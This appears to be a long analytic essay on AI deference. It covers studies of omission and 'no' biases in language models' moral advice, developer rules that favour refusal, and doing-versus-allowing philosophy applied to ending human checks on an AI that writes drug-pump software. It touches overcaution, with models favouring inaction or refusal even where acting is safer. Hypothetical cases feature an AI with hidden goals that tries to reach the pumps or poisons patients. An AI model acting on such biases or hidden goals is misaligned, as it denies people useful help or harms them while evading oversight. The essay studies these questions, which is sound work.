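In the first experiment, mostly with students in Karlsruhe, 17% of participants delegated the choice to the AI and 7% to the other person. In the second, with broader samples of Germans and Americans, 28% delegated to the AI and 18% to the person. Some participants in the second experiment knew that the researchers would carry out about one decision in ten, while others knew that the choice was imaginary. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 26% to 30% and lowered delegation to a person from 21% to 16%.

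This seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, but the experiments compared the AI with a stranger participants knew nothing about. Most participants made the decision themselves whether they could delegate it to the AI or to the stranger, so the experiments don't show that people prefer an AI's moral judgment to their own. Both options were also beneficial, and nobody risked being sued or confronted by an angry relative. People who delegate a choice between two worthy charities might well refuse to delegate a decision that could kill someone.

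The experiments also provide evidence about motive. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. In the first experiment, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, though they knew nothing about how it worked. Only 4% of those who chose a person gave that reason, while 44% admitted wanting to hand over responsibility. An AI may therefore give people a more respectable excuse for avoiding responsibility.

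Hüholt and Szech think people partly talk themselves into trusting AI with a decision. When participants could delegate to an AI, those facing a real decision rated its ability to make such choices at 2.81 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.63 among those facing an imaginary one. When the only delegate was a person, the ratings of AI were the same in both conditions. Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, existing opinions about AI can't easily explain the difference. The effect is small, though, and even the higher rating is below the middle of the scale. If the effect also occurs when more is at stake, a manager who dreads a decision will be a poor judge of whether an AI is fit to make it.

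### When consulting AI becomes normal

American malpractice law has traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with what other doctors normally do. That standard protects a doctor who ignores AI while few others use it, but can count against her once most do. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for failing to use an accurate AI tool that would have prevented an error. Under that argument, a doctor who declined to defer to the AI would have to justify her decision.

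Ordinary moral judgment may change in the same way. Tobia and colleagues found that people also thought most doctors would have accepted the AI's advice, and predicted that the advantage of accepting it would grow as AI became more common. The evidence so far is against that prediction, since the advantage among Americans fell from 1.22 points in 2020 to 0.42 in 2023. But the fall may not be real, because Tacconelli and colleagues, who ran the 2023 study, worded the question a little differently and told people to imagine themselves as jurors. Data from 2023 are also old by the standards of AI. Nobody has run the obvious test, which is to describe the same system as routine to some people and as new to others. Both teams told everyone that the hospital used it routinely.

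A warning leaves a record, so it can also change blame even when what is normal stays the same. The patient whom a correct flag would have helped is easy to identify, unlike the patients whom a delayed drug would have saved. This is true even if the hospital installed the system only last week.

But a hospital that never buys the AI system has no warnings to explain away, and Bernstein's participants judged the radiologist who had used no AI less harshly than the one who had rejected its advice. Until the law treats failure to use AI as negligence, fear of blame could lead some hospitals to avoid a useful tool while doctors elsewhere obey it too readily. An AI company could face the same incentives, because a manager who overrules a model's warning about a dangerous flaw leaves evidence against herself that she could have avoided by never letting the model look for flaws.

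## Language models that favour inaction in moral advice

A manager might ask a model whether to hand a risky task to an AI, and the answer will reflect any leaning the model has. If she then hands the task to an AI with the same leaning, that leaning will affect every decision the AI makes for her, and she may no longer be able to correct it.

A model that always favours leaving things alone, like a manager with a strong omission bias, will advise against handing a task to an AI and, once an AI does the task, against taking it back. It will give this advice even when the change would be safer, so favouring inaction is not the same as being cautious.

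### The same outcome from acting or not acting

A model may recommend doing nothing because of the outcome rather than because of a bias towards inaction. To separate these explanations, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, reworded dilemmas so that the same outcome followed from acting in one version and from not acting in another.

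*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments. The first compared 285 Americans with four models: OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1-Instruct. All of them answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. This held whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so strict obedience to moral rules can't explain the difference.

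404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in the group problems, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether the wording made it require action or inaction. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing.

The models also tended to answer "no" however a dilemma was worded. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether you should leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and "no" again when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping. In an experiment with everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", this kind of rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

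Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of both biases. The version Meta had tuned as a chatbot had strong biases, but the untuned original and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Maximilian Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. That is plausible, since a rater who sees one answer at a time can't notice that it contradicts the model's answer to the same question worded differently. But the comparison covers only one family of models and can't show which part of the tuning was responsible.

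All four models are now old, and others lean differently. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to divert a runaway trolley. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini 99.2%. Because they used only one wording, we can't tell whether o1-mini favoured acting or favoured saving more people.

### One deer, two questions

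Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test in which each scenario is worded in two ways. In one scenario, you hit a deer with your car and it lies in the road, badly injured and suffering. A friend with you knows how to kill it humanely. In the first wording, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether to have him kill the deer. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. The model must answer each question separately with yes or no.

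| Have him kill it? | Stop him killing it? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Suffers in the first case, dies quickly in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies quickly in the first case, suffers in the second | Action bias |
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Suffers in both | Consistent |

A model counts as biased towards omission only if it chooses inaction both times. A model that always chooses the option that leaves the deer alive may be wrong, but it doesn't show this bias.

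Lee and colleagues started from 680 ambiguous dilemmas and kept 218. To choose them, they had an AI model answer as a follower of each of five moral theories: utilitarianism, Kantian deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. They kept a dilemma if at least one theory consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. All ten possible pairs of theories conflict in at least one dilemma. Utilitarianism and deontology conflict by far the most often, in 166 of the 218.

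The table gives the share of dilemmas in which each of the eight models chose inaction both times. The last two columns show the results when the models were prompted to state a general moral principle before answering, or to think step by step.

| Model | Plain question | Principle first | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 33.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 89.6% | 38.1% |
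| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 19.7% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 6.0% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Average | 30.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |

In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Stating a principle first and thinking step by step each reduced the average bias from about 27% to about 11% in seven of the eight models. The eighth, Llama 3.1 8B, is the smallest of the open models, with 8 billion parameters. It became much more biased when it stated a principle first, which is the only reason that method looks less effective than thinking step by step across all eight.

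Part of the fall in omission bias came from a shift to the opposite bias. Across all eight models, the share of dilemmas in which a model chose to act both times rose from 6.2% to 11.1% with a principle first and to 14.3% with step-by-step reasoning. The share of consistent answers rose from 63.7% to 68.2% and 71.7% respectively, less than the fall in omission bias suggests.

Two other prompts meant to reduce omission bias increased it. The average bias rose to 40.4% when a model had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, and to 56.7% when it had to give a tentative answer and then imagine the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that commits to an answer too early then uses its reasoning to justify it. A manager who asks a model for a quick view and then tells it to consider the other side may therefore make its advice worse.

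The 30% average applies to dilemmas that Lee and colleagues selected because these divide moral theories. The average was about 12% on the dilemmas they discarded. They also tested five more models on the 218 dilemmas, and the rate ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o to 25.2% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 17.9%. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 chose action both times more often than they chose inaction both times. This is surprising for GPT-4o because Cheung and colleagues had found a strong omission bias in it and three other models. The two studies used different dilemmas and possibly different versions of GPT-4o, so neither result reliably predicts how the model would answer a new question.

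Choosing inaction under both wordings of a dilemma isn't always a mistake, and Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply that acting or not acting is morally better. In another of their scenarios, a doctor learns that a colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. One wording asks whether to report him, and the other asks whether to withdraw a report that will otherwise go ahead. She might reasonably decline to do either, because withdrawing a report can look like covering up a crime in a way that never filing one does not. The deer scenario offers no similar reason to choose inaction both times. The same animal bears either outcome, as the same child did in the vaccination case, so a preference for inaction protects nobody.

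### Disliking action or liking the word "no"

In every scenario Lee and colleagues used, choosing inaction means answering "no". A model biased only toward the word "no" would therefore get the same score as one biased against acting.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that models leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. Braun had expected them to agree too readily, as people in surveys often do. In English, replacing neutral A and B answers with yes and no increased the number of responses equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

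Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the components of this leaning in ten more recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, varied the order of the answers, and in some versions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to choose a course when choosing it meant saying "yes". About 70 of those points came from the word itself and 21 from the order of the answers. With neutral labels, the model had no detectable leaning towards rejecting the proposed course.

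GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. It passed the usual test of reversing the question, but with neutral labels it strongly tended to agree with whatever the question proposed. If one manager asked such a model whether to hand a task over and another asked whether to take it back, it might advise both to go ahead.

Huang also found that these pulls are strongest when a model is nearly undecided and vanish when it clearly favours one option. This offers another explanation for why Lee and colleagues found more apparent omission bias on dilemmas that divide moral theories. Models may be nearly undecided on those dilemmas, so that a bias towards a particular word determines the answer. Both explanations could be true, and the yes-or-no experiment can't separate them.

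For someone who wants advice, the remedy is the same either way. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words, they committed themselves to one course about 97.5% of the time, and their decisions agreed well with the ratings they gave each course separately. A manager can therefore ask for a written recommendation instead of a yes or no, and ask again in a new conversation with the default reversed. If the advice changes although the risks are the same, she has learned something about the model and very little about her decision. (Maier points out that nobody has yet measured how far these biases sway the people who ask.)

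### Rules that favour inaction on purpose

Developers also write preferences for inaction into the rules for their models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct, which its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code should guide development from 2027. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

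Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists a few things the model must never do, such as helping anyone make a biological weapon. These rules restrict only Claude's own actions. They don't require it to do whatever would prevent a biological attack, for example, so it can always obey all of them by refusing. Since no benefit can justify breaking these rules, no finite *w* describes them.

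Outside that list, Anthropic warns in its constitution that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe and that too much caution is a real risk. But it also asks Claude to take special responsibility for harm that Claude itself causes, and it puts tighter limits on intervening to prevent harm that nobody has asked Claude to address. This is close to the doing–allowing distinction. Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when doing so would turn out well. It accepts the possible downsides because people can't yet check an AI's motives and reasoning well enough.

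These rules are public, and someone chose them for stated reasons, unlike the bias that Cheung and colleagues found. They are also predictable, so a manager who knows where a model will stop can arrange for a person to take over. A refusal is usually reversible because someone else can do the task later, but nobody can recall a weapon design once it is released.

Such a rule can make sense even for someone who counts harms from acting and not acting equally. Suppose that copies of a model meet 1,000 situations in which they judge that breaking the rule would prevent a serious harm. In 950 they are right, and breaking the rule prevents one unit of harm each time. In the other 50 they have misjudged the situation or been tricked, and breaking the rule causes 30 units each time. Breaking the rule therefore prevents 950 units of harm and causes 1,500, so following it is better even though the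 models are right 95% of the time. If each mistake caused only 10 units, the total would be 500, and following the rule would do more harm than good.

A developer will find it hard to know which of these cases it is in. People will probably notice the 50 mistakes the model makes if it breaks the rule, but the 950 harms it fails to prevent if it follows the rule will look like ordinary misfortunes, much like the deaths of patients waiting for a drug. A developer who counts only the harms that its model causes will conclude that the rule works, whether or not it does. It could judge the rule more fairly by having people review a sample of refusals and estimate what followed from each.

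Training may also spread a preference for inaction beyond the cases where the developer wanted it. Meta presumably did not intend Llama to favour inaction in disputes between roommates. The comparison of Llama's versions does not isolate the effect of written rules, but it gives developers a reason to test their models with paired wordings after training.

The strongest reason for rules of this kind is that refusals are reversible, but this is true only if someone can take over. A driverless car that stops on a freeway creates danger immediately. Safety research usually allows more time, but a company that has deferred to AI for years may have nobody left who can finish the work when the model stops, so a refusal could be as hard to undo as a mistake.

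## Whether removing human oversight does harm or allows it

Under Anthropic's rules, Claude is more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent. To hold a developer to the same standard, we need to know which of the developer's acts do harm. Philosophers disagree about whether removing a safeguard does harm or allows it.

Suppose a company's AI writes software for hospital drug pumps, and an engineer must read and approve each update before it goes out. The company then moves the engineers to other work and lets the updates go out unread. A few weeks later, a faulty update that an engineer would have caught causes a pump to give a patient a fatal overdose. Whether the company killed the patient or only let her die depends partly on how we classify the removal of a barrier.

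### The firefighter's net

Jeff McMahan's best-known example has the same structure. Someone jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter places a self-standing net below. In one version, the jumper's enemy takes the net away. In another, the firefighter moves it to a second building to catch two other people. The jumper dies in both versions because somebody removed the net. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) argues that the enemy kills the jumper but the firefighter lets the jumper die.

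The enemy's malice could explain why he seems to be a killer. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, an overview of the debate, therefore describes a private citizen who takes a net from under the jumper to save his own wife. His motive is the same whoever owns the net, but he seems only to refuse the jumper help if the net is his own, and to kill the jumper if the net is the jumper's.

Ownership doesn't settle every case. If the citizen takes back his own net because the heat might damage its expensive frame, many people would call it murder, though they would not say that of someone who never put his net there. According to the overview, this citizen still allows the death, but he has to act to bring it about, which makes it look worse. People might react similarly to a company that ended its checks to save money.

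Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that the trigger in many guns works by removing a barrier, so removing a barrier is not an unusual way to harm someone. Anyone who counts every such removal as merely allowing harm would have to explain why shooting a person is killing.

### Starting a harm and letting it through

The modern debate began with Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In that paper and later ones, she treats a harm as the end of a sequence of events. On her account, someone who starts the sequence, or sustains it when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm. Someone who enables it by removing an obstacle, or who fails to prevent it, only allows harm.

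On this account, a company that ends its checks enables the overdose and so allows it, provided the company didn't start or sustain the sequence that led to it. The overview says that the sequence must be "appropriately independent" of the person's behaviour, and criticises Foot for not explaining what this means. It can't just mean that the danger existed first, as an example of Quinn's shows. A man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man lets his neighbour die, though the neighbour was in no obvious danger until the man left. An AI's faults may not be independent of the company running it in the way that the cold is independent of the man.

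Samuel Rickless agrees with Foot that removing a barrier only allows harm. He thinks malice distorts our view of the jumper's enemy, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five others would merely let the jumper die. A harder case for him is one in which an innocent man stands on a gallows trapdoor with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever. The trapdoor was keeping the man alive, so pulling the lever removes a barrier, but it is plainly killing. Rickless replies that no threatening sequence was under way until the lever moved, so whoever pulled it started one.

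### Counting the removal as an act

On Quinn's account, a person does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. The most direct contribution is the one that best explains the harm. The company's most direct contribution to the overdose was an action, the order to drop the approval step, so it did harm.

Bennett compares all the ways a person could have behaved at the time. If most of those ways would have avoided the harm, the person is "positively relevant" to it, which is his more exact substitute for doing harm. If most would have led to the harm anyway, the person is negatively relevant, which corresponds to allowing it. Nearly anything else the manager could have done that day would have left the engineers in place, so Bennett would also count her as doing harm.

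These accounts seem too strict about some removals. Suppose a doctor has just put a patient on a respirator when five more patients arrive who need it. If he unplugs the first patient to save the five, most people would say he lets the first one die. A company that moves its engineers to projects that save more patients resembles this doctor.

The accounts can also be too lenient. Suppose the engineers could stop a bad update, but the AI didn't need their approval, and their contract would end unless the manager renewed it. If she did nothing and the checks ended, both Quinn and Bennett would normally say that she allowed the overdose. But managers often choose which arrangements lapse by default, so a company could turn doing harm into allowing it by writing contracts that expire unless renewed.

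Bennett's test has other problems. In one of Quinn's counterexamples, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would save Bill, so by Bennett's test Henry does harm by sitting still, but most people would say he lets Bill die. The same problem would arise for a manager who sat and watched a dangerous update go out when pressing any key would have stopped it.

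Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is more relevant to competition in AI. An assassin named Sassan shoots Victor, while a second assassin stands ready to shoot him if Sassan hesitates. Most of what Sassan could have done would still have left Victor dead, so Bennett's test implies that Sassan only allowed the death. That can't be right, since he pulled the trigger. Similarly, if a company gives its AI a dangerous power, the fact that a rival would have done the same doesn't mean the company only allowed the resulting harm. If the harm was inevitable, the company may have made less difference, but it still did the harm.

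### Whose barrier it was

McMahan argues that a person who removes a barrier merely allows the harm if he supplied the barrier himself and it either still needs something from him or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise he does harm. In McMahan's example of a barrier that is not yet working, you learn that your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to give 10% of your income to save people in a poor village. If you telephone to stop him, you allow the villagers to die.

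The company supplied its own engineers and has to keep paying them, so by McMahan's rule it allowed the overdose. If a regulator had placed inspectors at the company and the company had locked them out, the company would have done harm by removing somebody else's barrier.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, thinks McMahan's conditions are the wrong ones. She changes the village example so that the interest on your savings has fed the villagers for over a year. The aid is working and needs no effort from you, but if you withdraw your money, you still only allow harm. She concludes that the distinction between doing and allowing harm here depends on whether the barrier requires the continued use of something that belongs to you.

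Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, object to giving ownership this role. They accuse McMahan of calling some withdrawals "letting die" because he already thinks them permissible. If he does, the distinction can't explain why they are permissible. The company would be arguing in a circle if it said that it may end the checks because ending them only allows harm, and that ending them only allows harm because the checks are its own to end.

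Persson and Savulescu propose a test that doesn't depend on ownership. Roughly, you let something happen if it would also have happened had you made no decision about it. If the company hadn't decided to end the checks, engineers would still have read the update, so by this test the company caused the death. Persson and Savulescu don't conclude that the company acted wrongly, because they deny that causing a death is in itself harder to justify than allowing one.

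### An unbroken chain of facts

Woollard answers the charge of circularity differently. She thinks the doing–allowing distinction exists to protect what belongs to people, so it isn't surprising that ownership helps to draw it. On her account, a person does harm if an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts connects her behaviour to the victim. Facts about what is the case are substantial, so Bob does harm if he pushes a boulder that rolls down a hill and crushes Victor. The absence of something is normally only a background condition. If Bob instead drives his own car out of the boulder's path, his behaviour is connected to Victor's death through the absence of a car, so he only allows the death.

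In the hospital example, the company reassigns the engineers, nobody reads the update, and the pump gives a patient an overdose. The sequence of events from the reassignment to the overdose has a gap where an engineer would have read the update, so ending the checks would normally count as allowing the harm.

Blair (2015) sets out the exceptions in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's book. A barrier's absence becomes part of the chain leading to harm if the barrier belonged to the victim, if it belonged to a third party who had legitimately authorised its use to protect the victim, or if the victim had a claim to it that didn't rest merely on need. So if Bob moves Victor's car out of the boulder's path, he does harm. If the company had promised patients that an engineer would read every update, ending the checks would probably count as doing harm too.

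An absence can also be substantial when it contradicts what everybody takes for granted. Woollard uses this to explain why Foot's absent actor does harm. She would give the same explanation for the case of a woman who is fed up with car thieves and removes the brake cable from her own car. A thief steals the car, can't stop on a steep hill and dies. The woman seems to have done harm, although the car and the cable were hers. A company that quietly ended its checks while hospitals assumed they continued would be in a similar position.

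Blair objects that this makes the classification depend too much on what is common. If people in the neighbourhood regularly removed their brake cables, and thieves knew it, a missing cable would surprise nobody. Woollard's account would then imply that the woman only allowed the death, but Blair thinks she would still have done harm.

The objection matters for AI because expectations about checking may change quickly. Human reviewers at Anthropic already see only a tiny share of the transcripts that its monitoring flags. If most developers stopped checking their systems, having no check would become normal, and a company that dropped its own could then count as allowing harm rather than doing it, even though its behavior was the same. On Woollard's account, this wouldn't be true of every developer, because patients to whom a company had promised a check would still have their claim. But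 people outside the company seldom have such a promise.

### A third category

Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry with Gerhard Øverland conclude that removing a barrier is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it, but they disagree about what follows from this.

Hanser calls taking away help that would have saved someone "preventing people from being saved". He thinks it is normally no worse than allowing harm, but is worse if what the victim needs doesn't belong to the person who takes it away. Hall calls it "denying resources" and thinks its morality depends largely on who has a right to the resource. On both views, a company can more easily justify dismissing its own engineers than shutting out a regulator's inspectors.

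Barry and Øverland use the word "enabling" for cases where something a person did was relevant to a harm, but no complete causal process connects her action to the victim. They think we should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it. In terms of the weight *w*, someone who counted harm done five times as heavily as harm allowed might count enabled harm two or three times as heavily.

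The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Barry, Lindauer and Øverland in which people treated enabling as a separate category, both in describing it and in judging it. This is some evidence that the third category fits ordinary thinking, but it doesn't show that ordinary thinking is right. McMahan suspected that a clearer view of the distinction might make the intuitions behind it look less well grounded.

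### Three acts of deferring

Companies can defer to an AI without removing any check. In the hospital example, the company might give an AI that had only written software direct control of the pumps, and the AI might then give a patient an overdose. Or the company might have the AI build its successor, which might then write the fatal update. The table classifies each act separately. It treats the AI's behaviour as a physical process, like the boulder's roll, and leaves aside for now whether the AI's own choice matters.

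| Account | Ending human checks | Giving the AI new powers | Assigning it to build its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot, Rickless | Allowing, by enabling | Doing | Doing |
| Quinn, Bennett | Doing, if it takes an action | Doing | Doing |
| McMahan | Allowing, if the checks were the company's own | Doing | Doing |
| Woollard | Allowing, unless victims had a claim to the checks or everyone took them for granted | Doing | Doing |
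| Hanser, Hall, Barry and Øverland | Neither | Doing | Doing |

The accounts agree about new powers and successors because in both cases the company adds something that leads to the harm. In the first case, the company connects the AI to the pumps, the AI sends a command, and the pump delivers the overdose. A successor adds more steps of the same kind to this sequence.

The company's uncertainty about whether harm would follow doesn't affect whether it did harm or allowed it. If a poisoner's victim dies, the poisoner has killed him, even if the victim had a 20% chance of surviving. A driver who runs over a pedestrian without noticing has also killed her if she dies. Likewise, the company can't use its estimate of a 4% risk to argue that it only allowed a death.

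But it can be hard to tell whether a company has given an AI a new power or removed a barrier, because handing over a password and lifting a block on the AI's account may let it do exactly the same things. Rickless's answer to the gallows case helps here. If nothing was threatening the patients before the company lifted the block, lifting it started the danger.

Suppose an AI with hidden goals had been trying to reach the pumps for months and only the block had stopped it. On Foot's and Rickless's accounts, a company that lifts the block seems to enable a threat that already existed, so it merely allows the harm. If the AI were error-prone but had no harmful goals, the same decision would start a new sequence and count as doing harm. It is hard to believe that the company merely allows harm when the AI was already trying to hurt people but does harm when it wasn't, which is a reason to doubt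 that enabling is always a form of allowing.

The column on human checks leaves out the fact that most developers run the AI themselves. A driver who shuts his eyes removes a safeguard, but he does more than enable the crash that follows, because he is driving. Similarly, the pump company keeps the AI running and supplies the AI's updates to hospitals. If we treat the AI as a machine, an unbroken causal chain connects that conduct to the patient, and it would have done so even if an engineer had read the update and missed the fault. Ending the checks therefore makes the company more likely to do harm, even on accounts that classify ending them, by itself, as allowing harm.

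The firefighter's case fits an outsider better. If an auditing firm lends its engineers to the pump company and then withdraws them, it removes a barrier against a danger that comes from the company's operations. Philosophers would disagree about whether the firm did harm or allowed it.

### When the AI chooses to do harm

All of this treats the AI as a machine, but an AI that can plan may be more like a person the company gave a job to. If you lend your car to a friend who deliberately runs somebody over, you haven't killed the victim. Woollard notes that we don't usually say a person did or allowed a harm if the sequence leading to it ran wholly through someone else's independent will. If an AI has such a will and its decision harms a patient, the company might have neither done nor allowed that harm.

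In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard describes a disagreement about whether machines can be agents of this kind. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that agency requires beliefs or desires and that these require consciousness. They think machines lack consciousness, so they see a driverless car as more like an earthquake than a driver. Christian List thinks that AI systems can have beliefs and desires in the same sense as a corporation can, and that engineers could build some that make moral judgments and count as morally responsible.

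If Talbot and colleagues are right, no other agent's choice could break the causal chain between removing oversight and the resulting harm. They say that deploying a machine that will kill a particular woman hardly seems less wrong than killing her yourself. But the programmer in their example intends the machine to violate her rights, while a company that lets an AI update pumps doesn't intend to violate anyone's rights.

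Quinn's example of a train shows how someone can do harm through a machine without acting. You are on a train that is taking you to rescue five people when you see a man trapped on the track ahead. You could stop the train by pulling a cord, but then you would reach the five too late. Quinn thinks that if you let the train run on, you kill the man, because you control the train and want it to go forward to get you where you need to go. If you failed to stop it for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded somebody else stopping it, he thinks you would only have let the man die.

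A developer that can switch its AI off but leaves it running because it wants the work done is partly like this passenger. One test would be how the developer reacts if a regulator proposes to pause the AI. If the developer resists because it wants the AI's output, it is having the AI continue for its own purposes, as the passenger is with the train.

But the passenger wants the very movement that kills the man, whereas the company wants updates that work. If a faulty update results from a mistake, the AI was at least doing the job it was given, and the comparison with the train is fairly close. An AI with hidden goals that deliberately poisons patients is pursuing an aim its developer doesn't share, so Quinn's account gives much less reason to say that the developer acted through it.

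Woollard agrees with Quinn that we can act through objects but disagrees about when we do. Suppose you see a log rolling towards your enemy and could easily block it with a stone, but you don't because you want him hurt. You control what happens and intend the harm, yet you seem to allow it rather than do it. Now suppose your car skids towards a pedestrian, and you are too frightened to steer away. You don't intend the harm, but most people would say you hit her. We treat a car as an extension of its driver, so what it does counts as something the driver does.

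If she is right, a developer can do harm through an AI whose behaviour it never wanted. Whether the developer has done the harm depends on whether we identify it with the AI, as we identify a driver with a car, and this is one of the questions she leaves to future conventions. Those conventions might even treat the AI itself as an agent, so that the rule against doing harm would apply to it whether or not any human counted as having done the harm.

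Woollard does rule out one convention. Suppose a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. The passenger will die unless the car drives on and crushes the pedestrian. She thinks the car must stop, as a human driver would have to. The simplest explanation is that people keep their protection against having harm done to them even when a machine would do it.

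Kamm (2020) reaches a compatible view by separating two kinds of reason for the rule against doing harm. Some concern the victim's moral status, which a machine can violate just as a person can. Others concern how things look to the agent, and these may not apply to a machine that has no experiences. A patient poisoned by an AI therefore has much the same complaint as one poisoned by a person, though this doesn't settle whether her complaint is against the developer.

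Sven Nyholm compares machines that people can still adjust and switch off to subordinates who work under supervision, and thinks that the people in charge remain responsible for what the machines do. This view fits a developer that keeps firm control of its AI better than one that has made a full handoff, where the staff no longer understand the AI's work and may be unable to stop it.

The more control a developer gives up, the more independent the AI becomes, and the easier it is for the developer to say that someone else did the harm. This would be a strange excuse, because the developer chose to make the AI independent. A general who gives up control of his troops is still responsible for giving it up. But being responsible for a decision isn't always the same as doing everything that follows from it, and it remains unsettled whether the developer does or allows the harm caused by a truly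 independent AI.

### Taking away an AI that works

Someone who refuses to defer to an AI often seems only to allow harm. If a hospital never installs an AI that would have caught overdoses, it fails to prevent them, which counts as allowing harm on all the main accounts of the doing–allowing distinction. Switching off such an AI after it has worked for a year is different, because that removes a safeguard already in place.

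The accounts then give the same verdicts as they gave for human checks. Quinn and Bennett would say that the hospital does harm, while Foot and Rickless would say that it enables harm and so allows it. McMahan would say that the answer depends on who supplied the AI. A critic of deference can't consistently use Quinn's account to say that ending human checks does harm and Foot's to say that switching off an AI safeguard only allows harm.

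Ownership can make withdrawing an AI look worse. Suppose a patient has bought a pump with a built-in AI that prevents overdoses, and the maker stops trusting the AI and disables it remotely. This is something like driving Victor's car out of the boulder's path. On Woollard's account, the maker does harm if the patient then dies of an overdose that the AI would have prevented.

Withdrawing an AI can also create a new danger. Persson and Savulescu describe a dying patient whose body has adapted to a drug so that he will die of shock, rather than of his disease, if doctors stop giving it to him. They count stopping the drug as killing him, and think that even McMahan's defenders should agree. A hospital whose staff have forgotten how to set doses after years of relying on an AI could be in a similar position. If it switched the AI off overnight and nurses then made fatal mistakes, those deaths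 would result partly from the staff's loss of skill, not only from the dangers the AI had been guarding against.

Keeping a task with humans can also do harm through those mistakes. If the pump company takes the AI off the job and its own engineers write a fatal update, the company has plainly done harm. It chose between two ways of supplying software, either of which could kill. Foot discussed a driver whose runaway trolley will kill five people unless he steers it onto a track where it will kill one. She thought he may steer towards the one, because he will kill somebody either way. When both humans and AI would do harm through their mistakes, the doing–allowing distinction likewise gives no reason to prefer the humans.

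Even when refusing to use an AI merely allows harm, the refusal may be harder to excuse than a person's refusal to help. Woollard discusses an example of Geoff Keeling's in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could save the crowd by hitting him, but Keeling thinks requiring it to do so would be too demanding. Woollard isn't persuaded that this holds when the car is empty. People are often entitled to refuse to help because their bodies belong to them, but an empty car has no such claim to its body. The requirement also need not mean extra work for the car's programmers, since they have to decide how it will react anyway. She leaves open whether hitting the motorcyclist would be permissible.

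Owners have some claim to decide how others use their property, though Woollard thinks this claim is much weaker than their claim to their own bodies. A company that refuses to let its AI warn a hospital of an overdose therefore can't use the excuse of a bystander who would have to risk his life to help.

### Which handoffs do harm

If an AI causes harm by doing its assigned work badly, then on most accounts a company that gave it new powers or assigned it to build its successor has done that harm rather than allowed it. The same is true of a company that stops checking such an AI but keeps running it, although philosophers dispute whether ending the checks does harm by itself. That dispute matters most for auditors, regulators and others who remove a check on an AI that somebody else runs. These judgments are all less certain if the AI causes harm in pursuit of hidden goals, because they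 then depend on whether its choice counts as its own or its developer's.

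## Developers who created the danger they would leave in place

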